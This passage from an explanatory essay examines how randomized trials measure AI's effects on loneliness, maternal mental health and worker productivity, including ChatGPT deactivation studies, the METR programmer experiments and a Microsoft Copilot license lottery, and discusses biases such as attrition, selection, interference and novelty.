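The other trial with a long follow-up found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the trial, which was published in *JAMA Network Open* and followed 400 American participants from racial and ethnic minorities for a year. All were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. A random half got access to a maternal health chatbot, and the rest got a children's book every month. After a year, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher than the book group for anxiety (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96) and 0.23 points lower for depression (−1.05 to 0.59), so neither difference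 was distinguishable from zero.

The maternal trial was large enough to exclude a benefit as big as Mindsurf's. Angelucci and colleagues found that Mindsurf reduced depression by about 1.5 points on a nearly identical questionnaire, and the maternal trial's interval excludes any average reduction greater than 1.05 points. But Mindsurf's participants in Mexico had to be distressed to take part, so they had more room to improve. The maternal chatbot may also have had a different purpose. *A chatbot providing health information for mothers*, the registration of what appears to be the same trial, describes a tool called Rosie that answers health questions, and better information about vaccinations or breastfeeding need not relieve depression.

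According to 2 Minute Medicine, an earlier trial found that the chatbot Woebot greatly reduced depression and anxiety among 184 women who had recently given birth. These women already had symptoms, Woebot offered therapy, the trial lasted six weeks, and the control group was on a waiting list. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

### What the other group does

The choice of comparison group can change the apparent effect of a chatbot even if its users fare exactly the same. Suppose they end a trial with an average loneliness of 48 out of 100. These invented figures show what researchers would conclude:

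| What the comparison group does | Its average loneliness | Apparent effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for access to the chatbot | 52 | 4 points less lonely |
| Carries on as usual | 50 | 2 points less lonely |
| Writes a journal | 48 | No effect |
| Texts another person | 44 | 4 points lonelier |

A waiting list can make a treatment look better than it is. The women in Mexico had responded to an advertisement about emotional well-being, and half of them had to wait for the app. If they knew free access was coming, some may have put off looking for other help. Women with the app were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month than women on the waiting list. Angelucci and colleagues think the app made therapy easier to seek or more useful, but the same gap would appear if women on the waiting list postponed therapy.

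Some evidence suggests that conversational AI can do better than group therapy as well as a waiting list. Anat Schoshani and colleagues randomly assigned distressed university students to a conversational AI, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that the AI group ended with less anxiety than the therapy group. The researchers still see it mainly as an "adjunct or early intervention tool", according to Psychiatric News.

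In the student trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, messaging a chatbot eased loneliness no more than writing in a journal did, and less than texting another student. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the 296 participants were in their first semester at university. Each day for two weeks, they texted a student they didn't know, messaged the chatbot or wrote one sentence in the journal.

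The result doesn't show that human words are better than an AI's. Metko, in a summary of the trial, notes that the paired students met in person at the start. They also gained an acquaintance at their new university whom they could see again. The comparison with the journal is also imprecise. With about 100 students in each group, the 95% interval would extend about 0.28 standard deviations on either side of the estimate before any adjustment for initial loneliness, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as Mindsurf's.

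Other experiments may have been more favorable because they were short. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that companion chatbots relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that in the student trial, negative mood fell immediately after people talked to the chatbot, but after two weeks they were as lonely as the journal group.

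The largest trial had the least favorable result. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate dinner alone more often. Fortune (2026) puts the number of participants at 12,365 and reports that the first group nevertheless enjoyed the conversations.

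The researchers had registered the experiment in advance, and several outcomes show effects in the same direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the experiment is so large that a result can be statistically significant without being important. If everyone answered the final survey, a difference of only 0.04 standard deviations would be significant, and few people would notice a change that small.

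The comparison with ordinary life shows what happens if people take up daily personal conversations with AI, but it doesn't isolate the AI's effect. The instructions also made people think about their personal lives every day for a month, and that alone could make someone feel lonelier. Two other trials hint at such an effect. Luettgau and colleagues found that people felt slightly worse just after discussing a problem than after discussing a hobby. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower after a month of personal conversations than after a month of talking about politics. Everyone in both trials talked to an AI, so the topic must have made the difference. A comparison group that wrote privately about the same personal subjects would show how much of the French result comes from the AI.

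### Blinding, self-report and follow-up

Patients in a drug trial can take identical-looking pills without knowing which contain the drug. A trial that compares two versions of an assistant can likewise avoid telling participants which version they have. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants noticed how their AI behaved, but did not know which version they had. But participants always know whether they have a chatbot, a journal or a place on a waiting list. Those who expect AI to help may report feeling better, and those who have read that chatbots cause loneliness may report feeling lonelier.

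Angelucci and colleagues tested whether women were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They told a random subset the study's main hypothesis, and this did not increase the estimated benefit. The benefit was also no larger among women who were more prone to give socially acceptable answers. These checks make it unlikely that women were deliberately trying to please the researchers, but they don't rule out an effect of disappointment among women who had to wait. The researchers also cite a computer test of attention as difficult to fake, but it is weak support because responses were faster at one month and the effect over the whole trial was not significant.

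Questions about specific events are better than questions about feelings alone. Someone may be unsure how lonely they are but can usually remember whether they had dinner alone. The French trial included such questions, as did the Mexican one, which asked about missed work and bedtimes. But the participants who answered them knew which group they were in. Researchers could also ask a participant's friend or partner how often the two had met, without telling them which group the participant was in.

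Most of these trials ended within a month, long enough to detect a quick effect but not a friendship that slowly lapses because someone takes every problem to an AI. They also seldom show what happens after people stop using the AI. Using a waiting list as the control group makes long follow-up especially difficult, because the comparison ends once that group gets access, as it did after six months in Mexico. The maternal trial could follow both groups for a year because the parents in its control group received children's books and were not waiting for the chatbot.

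## Experiments that withhold AI from existing users

In most of the trials described so far, researchers gave people an AI. These trials are getting harder to run because people who don't already use AI are becoming scarce. The results for new users also reflect the product's novelty, and few trials last long enough for a habit to form. Some researchers have therefore turned to deactivation experiments, in which they pay existing users to stop for a time. Dora Zhao, a Stanford doctoral student, chose this design for a trial with ChatGPT users because she wanted to study "the effects of sustained usage" (Dolan 2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*).

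### Why stopping is not starting in reverse

Suppose an analyst takes ten hours to write a report before she has AI and six hours with it. Two years later she loses access and takes twelve hours, because she is out of practice. Starting saved her four hours, but stopping costs her six. In general:

*effect of starting = outcome while using AI − outcome if never used*

*effect of stopping = outcome after stopping − outcome while using AI*

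The two effects differ here because the analyst ends up two hours slower than if she had never started using AI. A deactivation experiment measures only the second effect, so it can't detect those two hours. Detecting them would require a control group without AI from the start, like the one Grace Liu and colleagues used.

A short break from AI also differs from a permanent one. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, who kept diaries while going without them for four working days. The participants found web searches tedious, accepted rougher writing and put some tasks off until the study was over. People can't postpone work for a year, so a short trial may miss some of what they would lose by giving up AI. It may also exaggerate other effects, such as the frustration of the first few days.

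Some of the ten participants turned to other people for help. They disliked bothering anyone, but two found this help better than AI's. One student said she would not have joined the study with a coding assignment due. Larger trials face the same problem, since the people who need AI most are the least likely to agree to give it up.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Few used it mainly for companionship. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations.

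The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up all AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to give them up for one day. Those who complied earned $80 for the fourteen days or $5.71 for the one day, which is the same daily rate. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including any sent from a phone. The researchers also asked participants whether they had used AI, because the extension could not detect the use of other companies' AI apps on a phone.

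A one-day break is too short to have much effect, but it makes the control group's experience more like the treatment group's. Everyone agrees to give up AI, installs the extension and answers the same surveys. Zhao and colleagues hoped this would make the purpose of the study harder to guess and keep dropout rates similar in the two groups.

Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the treatment group than in the control group (p = 0.03). That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The estimate is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who broke the ban. The treatment group also reported more social support and more frequent contact with people in person. The abstract lists time spent socializing among the significant effects, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.08), only its growth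 over the two weeks. There was no detectable change in time spent working, emotional state, or broader psychological well-being.

Two weeks after the break ended, the treatment group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 for the first estimate and 0.03 to 0.30 for the second, so the effect may not have grown. But it is surprising that the effect lasted, because if AI makes users lonelier by taking the place of other people, their loneliness should return when they resume using it.

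One explanation is that the treatment group did not fully resume using AI. At the follow-up, they reported using it 0.43 standard deviations less than the control group. However, ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time. Those records cover only some participants and only one assistant, so the self-reports could still be right. Alternatively, people who had just been paid to give up AI may have underestimated how much they had gone back to it. If so, their answers about loneliness and socializing could be biased too.

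### Did people turn to each other instead?

Zhao and colleagues think that AI displaces small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. When they asked the treatment group about changes in their social lives, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement and 42.3% little or no change. But only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI. If those people accounted for the whole 0.10 standard deviation fall in loneliness, their own loneliness would have had to fall by an average of 1.3 standard deviations (0.10 ÷ 0.077), which is implausibly large. Others may have done the same without mentioning it. Some also said that they sought out more conversation, spent less time on their devices or felt more present with other people, so displaced requests for help are probably only part of the explanation.

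The researchers also estimated how much of the fall in loneliness came from changes in people's social lives. People who were socializing more after one week, or were more satisfied with their social lives, tended to be less lonely at the end of the study. But the researchers had randomized AI use, not socializing, so some other factor could have both improved people's social lives and made them less lonely.

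People with older ChatGPT accounts showed larger reductions in loneliness, but people who used AI for more hours a day did not. If AI crowds out human contact, heavy users should gain the most from stopping. Participants estimated their own hours, and errors in those estimates could hide such a pattern. The effect may also depend on how long people have relied on AI for everyday questions rather than how much time they spend on it each day.

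### Who joined and who left

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users. Of these, 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, 1,250 met all the criteria and 625 entered the trial. Participants may differ from people who refused, and random assignment can't correct for that. Someone whose job depends on ChatGPT would lose far more than $40 by giving it up for a week, while someone who already wanted to cut down might welcome the offer. The effect on people who refused could be larger or smaller than the effect measured in the trial, or in the opposite direction.

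Differential attrition, in which more people leave one group than the other, is a more serious problem because it can undo the random assignment. At the end of the two weeks, 86% of the treatment group and 74% of the control group completed the survey. So for every 100 people assigned to each group, the treatment group kept about 12 who would probably have left if assigned to the control group. The control group may have lost interest because it had no bonus left to earn after the first day.

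If those 12 people were unusual, they could create a difference even if giving up AI had no effect. They were among the 86 who remained, so to produce the whole 0.10, their loneliness would have to have fallen about 0.7 standard deviations more than everyone else's (0.10 × 86 ÷ 12). A gap that large seems unlikely for people who differ mainly in needing a larger payment to finish a survey, but a gap half as large would account for half the effect. In the worst case, they would be the 12 whose loneliness fell the most, and removing them would probably eliminate the effect.

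The researchers used a method that accounts for the earlier answers of people who later left. They also gave more weight to people who resembled those who had left, and got estimates of similar size. Neither method can correct for reasons for leaving that no survey recorded, which is also a limitation of the emulated trial of AI use and depression.

The trial was designed to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect it found. Repeated surveys gave more precision than a single survey at the end would have, but the estimate still had to reach about 0.09 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.05, for example, the trial could have found it significant only by overestimating it. The true effect is therefore more likely to be below 0.10 than the headline result suggests.

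The researchers also changed their analysis plan. They had registered a comparison of the groups only at the end, adjusting for where people started, but their main analysis used every survey and adjusted for demographic characteristics. They report that results were consistent without the demographic adjustment, and that a weighted version of the planned analysis gave estimates of similar size in the same direction. This makes it unlikely that the new method created the effect. But an estimate from fewer surveys would normally be less certain, and an effect with a p-value of 0.03 can easily stop being significant.

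As in other trials that compare AI with no AI, participants knew which group they were in and could guess what the researchers expected. The one-day control helps less with this problem, because the two groups did different things after the first day. The lack of change in emotional state is somewhat reassuring, since people trying to please the researchers would probably have said they felt better in general.

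A grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants. Zhao and colleagues say they chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the grant and that OpenAI had no role in the research. The result was unfavorable to OpenAI.

### What the Facebook trials found

Zhao and colleagues borrowed much of their design from economists who had paid people to leave social media. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) studies Facebook users before the 2018 American elections. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger trials from before the 2020 election. The effects in the table are in standard deviations.

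| Trial | Break (treatment, control) | People randomized | Completed the final survey | Effect of the longer break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks, 1 day | About 1,700 | Over 98% | Well-being 0.09 better |
| Facebook, 2020 | 6 weeks, 1 week | 19,857 | 90% | Emotional state 0.06 better |
| Instagram, 2020 | 6 weeks, 1 week | 15,585 | 86% | Emotional state 0.04 better |
| ChatGPT, 2026 | 2 weeks, 1 day | 625 | 80% | Loneliness 0.10 lower; no detectable change in emotional state |

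The ChatGPT trial was too small to find effects on emotional state like those in the 2020 trials. At its follow-up, the estimated improvement in emotional state was 0.076, larger than the Facebook effect, but the interval around it ran from about −0.07 to 0.22. Giving up ChatGPT could therefore improve people's mood as much as giving up Facebook did, or make it slightly worse. (The Instagram effect was itself no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.)

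Attrition was less of a threat to the Facebook results than to those of the ChatGPT trial. In 2020, people in the Facebook treatment groups were only about two percentage points more likely to finish than controls, while the ChatGPT trial had a gap of almost twelve points. Allcott and colleagues calculated how far the Facebook gap could have moved the results in the worst case, and the improvement in emotional state from leaving Facebook remained above zero.

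The Facebook trials also had a selection problem. In 2020, Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 1% took part, mostly because few people click on invitations to research studies. Participants were more liberal and more politically active than other users, and weighting could correct only for recorded differences.

The 2018 trial handled selection by price better. The researchers asked each person for the smallest payment they would accept to go four weeks without Facebook, rather than whether they would accept a fixed sum. They then randomized the 61% who named less than $102. Knowing each person's price let them compare participants who valued Facebook more with those who valued it less, and they found no consistent difference in the effects. This is some reason to think people who named $102 or more would have responded similarly, although a ChatGPT user with a deadline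 may be different. Researchers could also ask for people's minimum payments in a trial of AI.

The 2018 trial also tests how well observational studies estimate Facebook's effect. Before the experiment, Facebook use among the same people was associated with well-being about 0.23 standard deviations lower, compared with an experimental effect of 0.09. Unhappy people may use Facebook more, which could explain the gap.

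Participants' reports of their own behavior were not reliable enough for these trials. A month after the 2018 trial, the treatment group reported spending 23% less time on the Facebook app than the control group. Among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's settings, the reduction was only 8% and not statistically significant. Participants in 2018 also said they had replaced Facebook with offline activities such as seeing friends. In 2020, software on some participants' phones showed that about three-quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The ChatGPT trial relied on self-reported socializing, so its finding that people saw more of each other needs a similar check.

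All these trials took a product away from individuals while nearly everyone else kept it, so the results may not apply to a whole office or school that gives up AI. A person who stops alone can still get help from a colleague who uses it, but she may also find it harder to keep up.

### Programmers with and without AI

Selection can bias results more when people know in advance how much AI will help them. Two experiments by Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), an organization that tests AI systems, show how. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on large, established software projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

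The researchers randomized tasks rather than people. Each programmer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether to allow AI for each task. Each programmer did some tasks with AI allowed and some without, which makes the comparison more precise because programmers differ greatly in speed. Because the list was fixed in advance, the results couldn't be inflated if programmers using AI split one job into several small ones. But the design can't show whether using AI changes a programmer's skill over time, because the same person works under both conditions.

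Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. A survey of these users would therefore have indicated a speedup when AI had actually slowed them down.

Becker and colleagues warn that the result applies to experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, and does not show that AI slows down programmers in other settings. Fewer than half of the participants had used the experiment's main AI coding tool before. A reanalysis, *Modelling Variation in the METR Uplift Study*, estimates an average slowdown of 10% to 20%, but because the results varied so much, it estimates the probability of a slowdown at only 66% to 79%.

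METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with better tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. Among those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among the newcomers, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger.

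By then, many programmers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they left out tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

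### The cost of the missing tasks

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is:

*(60 × 5% + 40 × 50%) ÷ 100 = 23%*

Now suppose the programmer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most. The experiment can measure only the remaining 70:

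*(60 × 5% + 10 × 50%) ÷ 70 ≈ 11%*

The experiment finds less than half the true saving, although nothing is wrong with the randomization.

The size of the error depends on how many tasks are missing, which METR doesn't know. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of programmers who withheld any tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld. If the programmer in the example had withheld only ten tasks, the estimate would have been 20%, close to the truth. METR believes the problem affected a minority of programmers and tasks but probably excluded the most enthusiastic users of AI.

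Some programmers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI for them, and one finished none of those tasks. This is differential attrition again, with tasks dropping out instead of people. If programmers abandon the tasks that would take longest by hand, working without AI looks faster than it is. Time was also hard to record because some people worked on something else while an AI agent (a program that carries out a task by itself) was running.

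In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to estimate what the missing work might have contributed. In all the available data, AI reduced the time tasks took by about 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Adding missing tasks that resembled the 12% group would hardly change the average, so selection matters a lot only if the missing tasks were unlike almost everything that programmers submitted. The remark about two hours and 20 hours suggests that some were. TFD also calculated a saving of 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that the savings for these matched the highest estimates in the data. TFD presents this as a rough illustration, with assumptions chosen to favor a large saving.

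METR is considering several new designs, all with tradeoffs. If researchers set the tasks, programmers can't hold any back, but the tasks may not resemble their real work. If researchers assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing, programmers have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them may refuse to join, and the comparison becomes less precise. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more programmers to risk having to work without AI.

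Researchers could also offer different payments to randomly chosen groups of programmers, then randomize AI within each group as before. If the estimated savings were larger in the higher-paid groups, that would suggest that AI was most useful for the people and tasks missing at lower pay.

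## Randomized access in workplaces and products

A company with fewer AI licenses than employees can assign the licenses by lottery. Nobody has to give up a tool they rely on, so a lottery avoids much of the selection bias that METR found when programmers held back tasks. Employees also spend months doing their own jobs instead of tasks that researchers set.

### The Copilot lottery

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. The experiment randomized access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. When Copilot was new, each firm could buy at most 300 licenses. Participating firms agreed to assign at least 50 of them by lottery, to recruit at least two workers for every license in the lottery, and to keep those assignments for six months. Workers who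 won a license could use Copilot as they liked or ignore it.

Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent on email, meetings and documents, starting at least four months before anyone had a license. The researchers compared how these times changed for licensed and unlicensed workers at the same firm. The lottery alone would have made a simple comparison unbiased, but people differ greatly in how much email they deal with, and comparing changes removes most of that variation.

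Before the trial, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, which summarizes the study's 2026 update, reports that Copilot licenses reduced this by about 1.4 hours, or 12%, across everyone assigned one (the intention-to-treat effect). Among people who used Copilot, the reduction was about 2 hours, or 17%.

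The second figure follows from the first and the gap in use between the groups. In the second half of the trial, 80% of the workers assigned a license used Copilot. Some workers who lost the lottery got licenses anyway. If about 10% of the control group used Copilot, the gap was 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and:

*complier effect = 1.4 hours ÷ 0.7 = 2 hours*

Strictly, the 2 hours apply only to people who used Copilot because they won the lottery.

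The division assumes that winning the lottery changed people's email only through their use of Copilot. A licensed worker who never opened Copilot, for example, must have spent as long on email as she would have without the license. Training could violate this assumption. Licensed workers attended more large meetings in the first month, probably because some firms ran introductory sessions. If those sessions also taught people to check their inbox less often, the estimate would include the effect of that training as well as the effect of Copilot. The division also assumes that getting a license did not put anyone off using Copilot, which is easy to believe. Finally, it assumes that one worker's license did not affect another worker's email, which is less plausible.

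The estimate also depends on who counts as a user. In the 2025 version of the paper, the intention-to-treat effect was 1.3 hours and the complier effect was 3.6. That version counted people as users only if they opened Copilot in at least half of the weeks, which reduced the difference in the share of users between the two groups to about 0.36. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by 0.36 assumes that licenses saved time only for regular users. Suppose that 36% of licensed workers used Copilot regularly, another 54% used it occasionally and saved 0.8 hours each, and nobody in the control group used it. The regular users would then have saved (1.29 − 0.54 × 0.8) ÷ 0.36, or 2.4 hours, rather than 3.6. The 2-hour figure is more credible because its definition of a user leaves out fewer people who may have benefited.

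It is also unclear how much of the drop in email time was time saved. In the 2025 version, licensed workers opened only seven fewer emails a week, but their recorded email time fell by 77 minutes, or 11 minutes for every email they didn't open. This may be partly because the software treats email time as continuous until 15 minutes pass without the worker opening a message. Someone who spends a minute on each of three emails, at 9:00, 9:14 and 9:28, has a 29-minute session. If Copilot summarizes the middle one and she doesn't open it, her recorded time falls to two minutes, although she has saved only one minute of reading. The drop in recorded time may therefore partly reflect fewer interruptions, which are valuable but don't free up the same amount of time.

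Licensed workers replied to as many email conversations as before and spent as long in meetings, where they used Copilot most. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the trial, suggests that better notes make meetings more useful, so people may move more work into them instead of shortening them. Dillon and colleagues think coordination is the likelier reason. A worker needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting, but not to change how she handles her inbox.

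### When the control group has AI too

In the trial, workers without a Copilot license could still use ChatGPT, and the researchers could not see whether they did. Such use was probably common. Dillon and colleagues cite research finding that 41% of Danish workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023. The 1.4 hours are therefore the effect of adding Copilot to an office where some people already had another assistant. An employer deciding whether to pay for Copilot needs that estimate, but the total effect of AI on office work is a different quantity and may well be larger.

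This difficulty grows as AI spreads. If every employee eventually has a good assistant on their phone, a license lottery could show no effect even though AI had transformed the job.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, faced the same problem in a non-randomized study of programmers. Programmers with no recorded AI use might have been using AI privately, so they drew their comparison group from the same week one year earlier. This reduces the contamination, but the estimated effect also includes anything else that changed in programming over the year.

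### When colleagues share work

Interference occurs when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. Suppose a Copilot license saves its holder 1.4 hours a week but makes her emails longer, so each close colleague spends an extra 0.2 hours a week reading them. Licensed and unlicensed colleagues receive the same long emails, so a lottery within the office would still measure a saving of 1.4 hours. But if the firm buys licenses for everyone, each worker also has to read colleagues' longer emails. With seven close colleagues, about the average in the Copilot trial, that takes 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 hours a week, so the true saving is zero.

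Interference can also hide part of a benefit. If an employee who wins a license sends Copilot's meeting summary to the whole team, the unlicensed members save time too, so the difference between the groups understates the license's effect.

Dillon and colleagues looked for such effects by grouping workers by how many of their close colleagues had licenses. A license cut email time by 1.43 hours among those with more licensed colleagues and 1.16 hours among those with fewer, a difference that could easily be chance. This is weak evidence that interference was small, because the median worker had just one close colleague with a license, and even in the group with more, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had one. The comparison also measures only the effect of a worker's own license, so it would miss any burden that long emails put equally on workers with and without one.

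A better design randomizes whole offices, so that colleagues who share work get the same treatment. The trials in Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities similarly randomized classes. Randomizing by office makes the estimate less precise, because a trial with 40 offices has only 40 units to compare, however many people work in them.

### Novelty

People try new tools partly out of curiosity. In the Copilot trial, 55% of licensed workers used the tool in the first week, but use had settled at around 37% by the last two months. The reduction in email time was visible in the first month and persisted to the end, so curiosity seems to explain some of the early use but not much of the effect. Six months is too short to show what happens once managers have redesigned jobs around the tool or workers have forgotten how they managed without it.

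Novelty is a greater problem when a firm plans to give everyone access and randomizes only the order. MIT Sloan describes three trials of GitHub Copilot, a separate product that suggests code to programmers. Microsoft kept a control group without it for seven months and Accenture for four, but a third company gave it to everyone over two months. In such a rollout, researchers can compare people with and without access only during the early weeks, when users are most enthusiastic about the tool and least experienced with it.

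### When the product changes during the trial

If a company improves its assistant halfway through a trial, the comparison between the groups is still fair, but the result is an average over two versions, one of which is no longer in use. Staggered starts help a little in separating the effect of an update from that of experience with the tool. Firms in the Copilot trial began at different times between September 2023 and April 2024, so they reached their third month on different dates. If the effect had jumped in the same calendar month at every firm, an update would be a more likely cause than experience. Researchers can also record which version each person used each day, or ask the company to freeze the version during the trial.

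A change to the control group's product is easier to overlook. During the 2020 American election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues randomly assigned some Facebook users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, while the control group kept Meta's algorithmically ranked feed. After three months, the researchers detected no significant difference in political polarization, although the chronological feed had shown people more material from untrustworthy sources. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later objected that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking algorithm around the election, which reduced misinformation in the ranked feed.

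If they are right, the control group did not have Facebook's usual feed for much of the trial. The random assignment still supports a comparison between a chronological feed and the emergency feed, but not the broader conclusion that the usual algorithm protects people from untrustworthy sources or has no effect on their politics. A trial of an assistant would have the same weakness if the company tightened its safety rules for everyone after a scandal in the second month. Researchers would miss the change if they recorded only what happened to the treated group.

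### When both groups train the same model

Technology companies run thousands of randomized experiments, called A/B tests, on their own users each year, often to compare two versions of a product. These tests are large, and participants usually don't know they are in one, which removes the expectations that bias trials of well-being. But the company may be training its model on users' conversations while the test is running.

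Suppose a tutoring company gives half its students a version of its AI tutor that asks them to explain their reasoning. Their explanations reveal common mistakes, and the company uses all conversations to retrain the model behind both versions every week. The treatment group's conversations therefore improve the control group's tutor too. If the new version would raise test scores by five points, but two of those points come from better training data that both groups share, the experiment will show a difference of only three.

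The comparison can also hide harm. If the treatment fills the training data with something harmful, such as flattery, both groups' models get worse. The company could train a separate model on each group's conversations, but each would learn from only half the data, so neither would be quite the product that the company would launch. Freezing the model avoids both problems but leaves out whatever the product would have learned from its users.

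### More code, fewer additional releases

Workplace trials and A/B tests usually measure what software records automatically, such as minutes, messages or clicks. These are rarely the outcomes people buy an assistant to improve. Dillon and colleagues did not see what workers wrote, so they could not judge the quality of the emails. They also found no clear increase in the number of documents workers completed.

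In software development, researchers can follow work from the first line of code to the finished product. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. The study covered tools that complete lines of code, agents that edit code while the programmer watches, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting them.

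| What programmers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. These figures slightly exaggerate the contrast because they don't cover the same tools. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* explains that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, since those agents can't release software. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is still far more than 30%.

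Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do by hand, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and human effort at the next stage stays the same. In their model, the next stage's output rises by a factor of:

*[θA<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − θ)]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ*

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when it receives 1% more material, and σ measures how easily material can substitute for human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which means that material is a poor substitute for effort and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, for example, 2.8 times as many commits would raise the next stage's output by a factor of only (0.5 × 2.8<sup>−3</sup> + 0.5)<sup>−1/3</sup>, or 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of commits would raise it by a factor of only 1.26. The formula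 ignores the time programmers save, which they could use for reviewing to raise output further.

The same numbers could also mean that a commit contains less useful work than it used to, because people writing with AI may produce longer code and save it in smaller pieces. Some of the 180% would then not be a productivity gain, and a human bottleneck would not be needed to explain why that part disappeared. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. New apps became more common in the app stores they examined, but people's total use of new apps did not increase.

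The study also did not assign access at random. A programmer may install a coding agent in the week she starts an ambitious project, and would have written more code that month anyway. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with someone who had been equally active over the previous 12 weeks and was also active on the corresponding day. As a placebo test, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI. These precautions can't account for plans that had not yet affected anyone's activity. A new project produces commits at once and a release only months later, so this bias could even widen the gap between commits and releases. Field experiments with the earliest AI coding tools found that they raised productivity by about 26%, compared with 40% more commits in this study, though the two figures measure different things.

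An A/B test that measured commits would have found a large improvement. An employer should therefore measure the latest stage of the work it can, such as working software or resolved complaints, even if that requires a longer trial.

### Chance variation in replies

Researchers can also study a single feature of an assistant's replies, such as friendliness. Ordinary logs are a poor guide to its effect because assistants adapt to the user. Suppose people ask 100 questions about homework and 100 about relationships, and the assistant gives a friendly reply to 20 of the homework questions and 80 of the relationship questions. Suppose also that friendliness has no effect on whether people continue the conversation, but 60% of those asking about homework continue, compared with 30% of those asking about relationships. Then 36% of people continue after a friendly reply (20 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.3 = 36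 out of 100) and 54% after an impersonal one, so friendliness appears to make people less likely to continue.

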